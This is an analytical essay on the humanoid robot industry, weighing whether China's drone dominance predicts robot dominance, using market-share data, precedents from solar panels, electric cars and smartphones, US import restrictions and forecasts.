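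Batteries wear out predictably. A humanoid that runs for two hours on a charge and works eight hours a day uses four charges a day, so a battery that lasts 1,000 charges would wear out in 250 working days. The owner would then have the same problem as Skydio, which is finding a replacement pack that fits the machine.

Broken joints would shrink the fleet more gradually. If 5% of the working robots broke down each month and nobody could repair them, 54% of the fleet would still work after a year. Owners could slow this by taking parts from broken robots, until they ran out of the part that fails most often. The loss would hurt most in a workplace that had already let its staff go, because it would have to hire and train people while output fell.

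An army at war would have much less time than a factory to adjust to a cutoff. Ukraine uses up drones in months and loses ground robots constantly, so a cutoff would affect the front as soon as stocks ran out. A factory with 100 robots could prepare by storing enough parts for a year or two, but an army would need to store entire fleets, and their designs would go out of date in the warehouse.

### The case that robot supply matters less

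Current demand gives little support to forecasts of explosive growth. Epoch AI found that humanoid output was doubling every six months but said the trend was probably anomalous, because it started from almost nothing and depended on orders for research and marketing. Those orders could stop long before humanoids became useful enough to change an economy.

Reliability is a harder problem. A robot that met the Chinese planning form's standard for battery testing, 99% success on a 15-second task, would still fail more than twice an hour, and a person would have to notice and correct each mistake. SemiAnalysis says factories often require about 99.99% accuracy, or roughly one failure in 42 hours of the same work. Reaching that level could take much longer than building the robots.

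Another objection is that software matters more than hardware. Binder points out that remotely operated arms have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, so machines have long been able to do skilled work under human control. Denain and Rivière add that better software has let robots with simple grippers do precise tasks. If control is scarcer than hardware, the country with the best AI could buy hardware from several suppliers and keep most of the profit.

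This objection is strong while robots remain hard to control, but it weakens if AI developers solve that problem. A company can copy a working control program to a million robots in a day, but building the factories to make a million robots takes years. Control of production would matter most just after the software became good enough, when every country wanted robots at once and those with the factories could decide whom to supply first.

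## Is the drone industry a good guide to robots?

The drone industry is a better guide to which country will make the world's robots than to how many companies will share the business. Drones and robots use many of the same Chinese parts, but robots cost more, do harder work and go to buyers who can demand repairs and compensation. Industrial arms, electric cars, solar panels and smartphones each resemble robots in ways that drones do not. No company won most of the sales in any of those four industries, whereas DJI did in drones.

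### Drones and robots, feature by feature

| Feature | Civilian drones | General-purpose robots | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Chinese at almost every level | Chinese motors and magnets, Japanese and European screws, American chips | For simple robots |
| Price | About $1,000 for a good camera drone | About $30,000 for the average humanoid, $65,000 for one bought for production work | Poorly |
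| Buyers | Consumers first | Laboratories, shows and state-backed customers | Only with the early hobby years |
| Software | Mostly solved by 2016 | Skilled handling still unsolved | No |
| Safety approval | Light rules for small drones | Standards for walking robots unfinished | No |
| Repair and liability | Owner repairs or replaces it | A fault can stop a production line | No |
| Competing firms | A handful, with one clear leader by 2015 | Over 140 Chinese makers, two leaders | No |
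| US restrictions on private buyers | A decade after DJI had won | While the market was tiny | No |

The comparison between drones and robots is closest for parts, but Robotics Center (2026) points out that the drone supply chain is Chinese at every level, whereas Japan and South Korea make many important robot components. Some American robots already use few foreign parts. Agility, which assembles its Digit robot in Oregon, said that domestic suppliers provided 80% of the robot's 5,000 parts, according to DroneXL. That figure counts a bolt the same as an actuator, so it does not show whether Digit would pass the US cost test.

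Buyers judge a robot's price differently because a factory compares the robot with a worker, while a drone buyer compares one drone with another. The Chinese brokerage Guotai Securities, cited by MERICS, calculated that a humanoid in China has to cost no more than 160,000 yuan ($24,000), or two years' pay for a worker earning 80,000 yuan a year. 香港01's *泡沫破裂？* (2026) reports the consultancy Frost & Sullivan's count of about 1,200 humanoids sold for production work in the first half of 2026, for $78 million in total. That is about $65,000 each, or 2.7 times the brokerage's limit.

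If an American warehouse worker costs about $48,000 a year, the same two-year rule gives a price limit of $96,000, which is more than these robots cost now. American buyers are therefore waiting mainly for robots that work well enough. A lower price will not persuade them to buy a Chinese robot, as it persuaded buyers to choose the Phantom, at least until several makers' robots can do the job.

Few buyers want robots for work yet. Frost & Sullivan's 1,200 robots are about 5% of the humanoids shipped in those six months. Counterpoint Research put the share for manufacturing and warehousing at 18%, but that probably includes robots that factories bought to test. Huxiu (虎嗅) reports that research and education brought in 73.6% of Unitree's humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2026, while smart manufacturing and similar uses brought in only 2.64%.

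These customers resemble the hobbyists who bought flight controllers from DJI before the Phantom. DJI learned from them and then sold a finished product to a much larger public, and Unitree could do the same. Wang Huadong, whose firm invested in Unitree, ranks it with DJI among the few Chinese companies that clearly lead the world in their field. He recalls a visit to a Silicon Valley laboratory in March 2024, when eight Unitree robots still worked and most of the other brands' robots had broken. His firm's investment may bias him, but a laboratory would notice which robots broke, and reliability also helped DJI.

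The biggest difference between drones and robots is software. By 2016 companies were selling drones that could hold their position and avoid trees, and rivals could start from open-source flight software. Nobody has a robot that can reliably do whatever a new customer needs. A company that solves that problem could sell its robots well even if they cost more to build, and being close to Shenzhen's parts shops would matter less than it did for DJI.

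Safety rules will probably slow robots more than they slowed drones. In the United States, the pilot of a small commercial drone needs a licence, but the drone needs no airworthiness certificate. A factory can make a fixed robot arm safe by cutting its power, but a two-legged robot falls over without power and could injure someone. In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization began work on a standard for robots that balance themselves. Until it is finished, careful factories will keep two-legged robots behind fences or buy wheeled robots instead.

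Factories can also hold a supplier responsible for failure, as the Chinese start-up Yinghe found. *两年近30家机器人公司倒下* (张, 2026) reports that Yinghe won a contract worth nearly 90 million yuan in 2021 to automate a light-bulb workshop for Foshan Lighting. Two years after the deadline, the line still had not passed final acceptance. A court ordered Yinghe to return 26.9 million yuan and remove its equipment at its own expense, and the company is now in bankruptcy proceedings. Buyers who face this risk will favour suppliers with engineers nearby and enough money to pay for mistakes. That gives established factory suppliers an advantage they never had in camera drones, whose makers are not sued over lost production lines.

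Governments also acted at an earlier stage with robots than with drones. DJI had about 70% of the consumer drone market in 2015, and the FCC closed the American market to its new models ten years later. The agency listed foreign robots in July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. At that point Americans were using humanoids almost solely for entertainment and research, Semafor reported. Acting early spared most buyers the cost of replacing machines, but there was hardly any American production to protect yet.

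### Four other industries

The solar figures below and the sales totals behind the electric-car figures come from the International Energy Agency. The phone figures come from Counterpoint Research, and most are approximate.

| Industry | Share measured | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial arms | Chinese makers' share of installations in China | 30% (2020) | 57% (2024), 55% (2025) |
| Industrial arms | China's share of world exports | 5.9% (2020) | 16.7% (2024) |
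| Solar panels | China's share of world factory capacity | 55% (2010) | 75% (2021) |
| Electric cars | China's share of world sales | 40% (2020) | Nearly two-thirds (2024) |
| Electric cars | Tesla's share of battery-only cars | A quarter (2020) | A sixth (2024) |
| Smartphones | Share assembled in China | Three-quarters (2016) | Two-thirds (2021) |
| Smartphones | Apple's share of the industry's operating profit | – | 85% (2022) |

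Industrial arms are the existing product most like a working humanoid. Japanese and European companies led for decades because car plants wanted machines that ran for years without failing, and stayed with suppliers whose robots their engineers already knew. Chinese makers won newer customers first. They supply 85% of the robots installed in China's metal and machinery industry, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), but a much smaller share of those in its car plants.

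Chinese robot makers lost share in their home market in 2025, when foreign suppliers' installations there rose 27% and domestic suppliers' rose only 15%, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). This was probably because car plants bought 38% more robots that year. China's market grew so fast that Chinese makers still gained share worldwide. Based on figures in IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, their home sales alone made up 195,000 of the roughly 600,000 robots installed worldwide that year, nearly a third.

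The market for robot arms shows that a Chinese takeover can be slow where buyers care about reliability. But the foreign companies in that market were trying to keep customers they already had, and they have almost no customers for humanoids.

Solar panel production moved quickly to China. Japanese firms made nearly half the world's solar cells in 2005. Chinese companies then bought production equipment from Europe, borrowed heavily with help from local governments and state banks, and sold most of their panels to Germany and other countries that subsidised solar power. Panels are easy to compare by price per watt and need little service, so buyers chose the cheapest. Q-Cells, the German company that had been the world's largest cell maker, filed for insolvency in 2012. Since then dozens of Chinese companies have competed for the market, and none has held more than about a sixth of it.

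When the United States put tariffs on Chinese solar cells in 2012, Chinese makers opened factories in South-East Asia. Robot joints could follow the solar pattern more closely than complete robots will, because buyers can compare motors and reducers by specification. Tesla's Chinese suppliers are already preparing to build in Thailand.

Electric cars fall between solar panels and arms. Batteries decided the contest because they were the most expensive part and Chinese companies made them most cheaply, helped by years of state purchase subsidies. The lead passed from Tesla to many Chinese brands, including BYD, which outsold Tesla in battery-only cars in 2025. Trade rules then divided the market. Chinese cars are almost absent from the United States, which raised its tariff on them to 100% in 2024. Europe added duties of up to 35% that year, but Chinese brands kept gaining sales there. Electric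 cars are probably the best of the four precedents for robots, because the two share some parts and manufacturers.

In smartphones, the country that assembled the product earned little from it. The economists Yuqing Xing and Neal Detert calculated that assembly in China accounted for $6.50 of the $179 it cost to make an iPhone in 2009. In 2022 Apple sold 18% of the world's smartphones and took 85% of the profit. It designed the phones, wrote the software, ran the app store and could move orders between assemblers.

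An American robot company could copy this only if it controlled something the assemblers lacked. Unitree and AgiBot design and sell robots under their own names, so they are more like Samsung or Xiaomi than like Foxconn, which assembles most iPhones. Even if an American company earned most of the profit, the robots might still come from Chinese factories, and Beijing could stop those exports.

### Three possible outcomes

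A single company could dominate robots if one machine became good enough at many jobs to sell in huge numbers without much local service. Data from every robot at work could help train the software that runs the others, strengthening the company's lead in a way that had no real equivalent in drones. The sign of such dominance would be a company that keeps more than half the market for a year or more while cutting prices without losing profit margin, as DJI seems to have done.

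The robot market became somewhat more concentrated in the first half of 2026. AgiBot's share rose to 43%, from 30% in 2025, and the top five makers' share rose to 86%, from the 73% reported by Robotics & Automation News. But the combined share of AgiBot, Unitree and UBTECH slipped from about 78% in the first half to about 75% in the third quarter. Unitree's margins have also been falling, so neither AgiBot nor Unitree looks much like DJI yet.

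In the second outcome, one country dominates through many firms, as in solar panels. This requires parts makers that sell to everybody, engineers who change jobs, and local governments that each support a favourite company, all of which China has. The Chinese share of humanoids delivered outside China was at least about three-quarters in the first half of 2026. This outcome will have happened if that share holds after many of today's makers have failed and no single survivor has most of the sales.

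Separate markets would emerge if the US rule lasted, tariffs covered the robot arms and parts that the rule leaves out, and American makers reached large-scale production before the older Chinese models became obsolete. The clearest sign would be that the best-selling robot in the United States differed from the one in Europe and cost much more for similar abilities.

IDC's *What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?* (2026) models a case in which the rule stays in force until 2030. In this scenario, the rule separates the American market from others mainly by shrinking it. American humanoid sales would be 41% below IDC's normal forecast in 2027 and 58% below it in 2030, while sales of household cleaning robots would be only 18% below forecast in 2030. IDC expects American makers not to mass-produce humanoids until the end of 2028, and Chinese makers to send more of their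 robots to Europe.

The robot software company OpenMind thinks the FCC rule could raise the price of a $50,000 robot to $150,000, as reported in Koetsier (2026), *8 Experts Weigh In On The FCC Foreign Robot Ban*. That threefold rise is close to Morgan Stanley's estimate for removing all Chinese parts, which the rule does not require. The experts Koetsier consulted disagreed about the rule. Samuel Reeves, head of the robot safety company FORT Robotics, thinks it needlessly hurts allies. Brad Porter, head of the robot maker Cobot, called it a "sensible first step" but warned that "protection and leadership are different things."

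### Who predicts what

SemiAnalysis makes the strongest prediction, that China will dominate robotics as it did batteries and solar panels, by scaling up faster than anyone else. Kangyuxiao Li, an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar quoted by DW, claims only that Chinese makers are increasing production and cutting costs faster than most foreign competitors. Current shipments are consistent with both views, but few of the robots shipped do the factory work that SemiAnalysis has in mind.

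Others expect many of the Chinese companies to fail first. The head of GGII, a Chinese market research firm, predicts the first big shake-out in 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Android Sector to Face First Major Shakeout in 2027*. At least 29 Chinese robotics companies have closed, gone bankrupt or stopped work since the start of 2025, although many of them made other kinds of robot. 张 quotes the investor Wang Han, who expects more closures and compares them with the earlier failures of many electric-car makers.

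Investors put more than 100 billion yuan ($15 billion) into Chinese robotics in the first nine months of 2026, but funding has slowed recently. 虎嗅 reports that embodied AI companies raised 31.3 billion yuan in August but only 4.9 billion in the first half of October. A week-long national holiday explains part of that drop. A wave of failures would not necessarily weaken China's hold on the market, since a similar wave among electric-car makers left Chinese companies stronger.

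The case for an American software lead depends on AI models. According to MERICS, more than half the humanoid exhibitors at the CES trade show in January 2026 were Chinese, while Nvidia presented the models and simulation tools. MERICS suggests that this division of labour could shape the world economy for decades. Grant-Chapman and colleagues think that Chinese companies have a decisive lead in data because they have more robots in use. That lead is probably smaller than this suggests, because a robot that dances in a theme park collects little data that would help another robot pack boxes.

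Some analysts expect useful humanoids to take much longer. Interact Analysis puts the commercial turning point after 2032, and Grant-Chapman and colleagues think Chinese makers are years away from true autonomy. They add that factories may decide that cheaper, simpler machines are good enough. A long delay would hurt companies that depend on investors, including most start-ups in both countries. It would also make China's early lead less valuable if the robots that eventually sell are very different from those of 2026.

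Forecasts of numbers are easier to check:

| Forecaster | Prediction | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | About 28,000 humanoids sold in China in 2026 | Probably passed by September |
| Chinese industry ministry official | Over 100,000 made in 2026 | 38,000 shipped worldwide by September |
| Counterpoint Research | 100,000 installed in total by 2027 | Over 50,000 since the start of 2025 |
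| IDC | Over 510,000 shipped in 2030 | Needs growth of about 75% a year |
| Omdia | Over 1 million a year by the early 2030s | Too early to judge |

Fortune (2026) reported the Morgan Stanley and Omdia forecasts in June. The official's figure comes from 钛媒体's *人形机器人的2026，产量狂欢与落地迷思* (2026). To reach that figure, makers would have to produce more in the last three months of the year than they shipped in the first nine, unless the ministry counts machines that Counterpoint leaves out. IDC (2026) made its forecast for 2030 in April. The growth rate in the table assumes about 55,000 shipments in 2026.

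Counterpoint also expected logistics, manufacturing and car-making to take about 72% of the humanoids installed each year by 2027, four times the share that manufacturing and warehousing took in the first half of 2026. The total number of robots is close to Counterpoint's prediction, but the customers who would show that the robots are worth buying mostly have not bought them.
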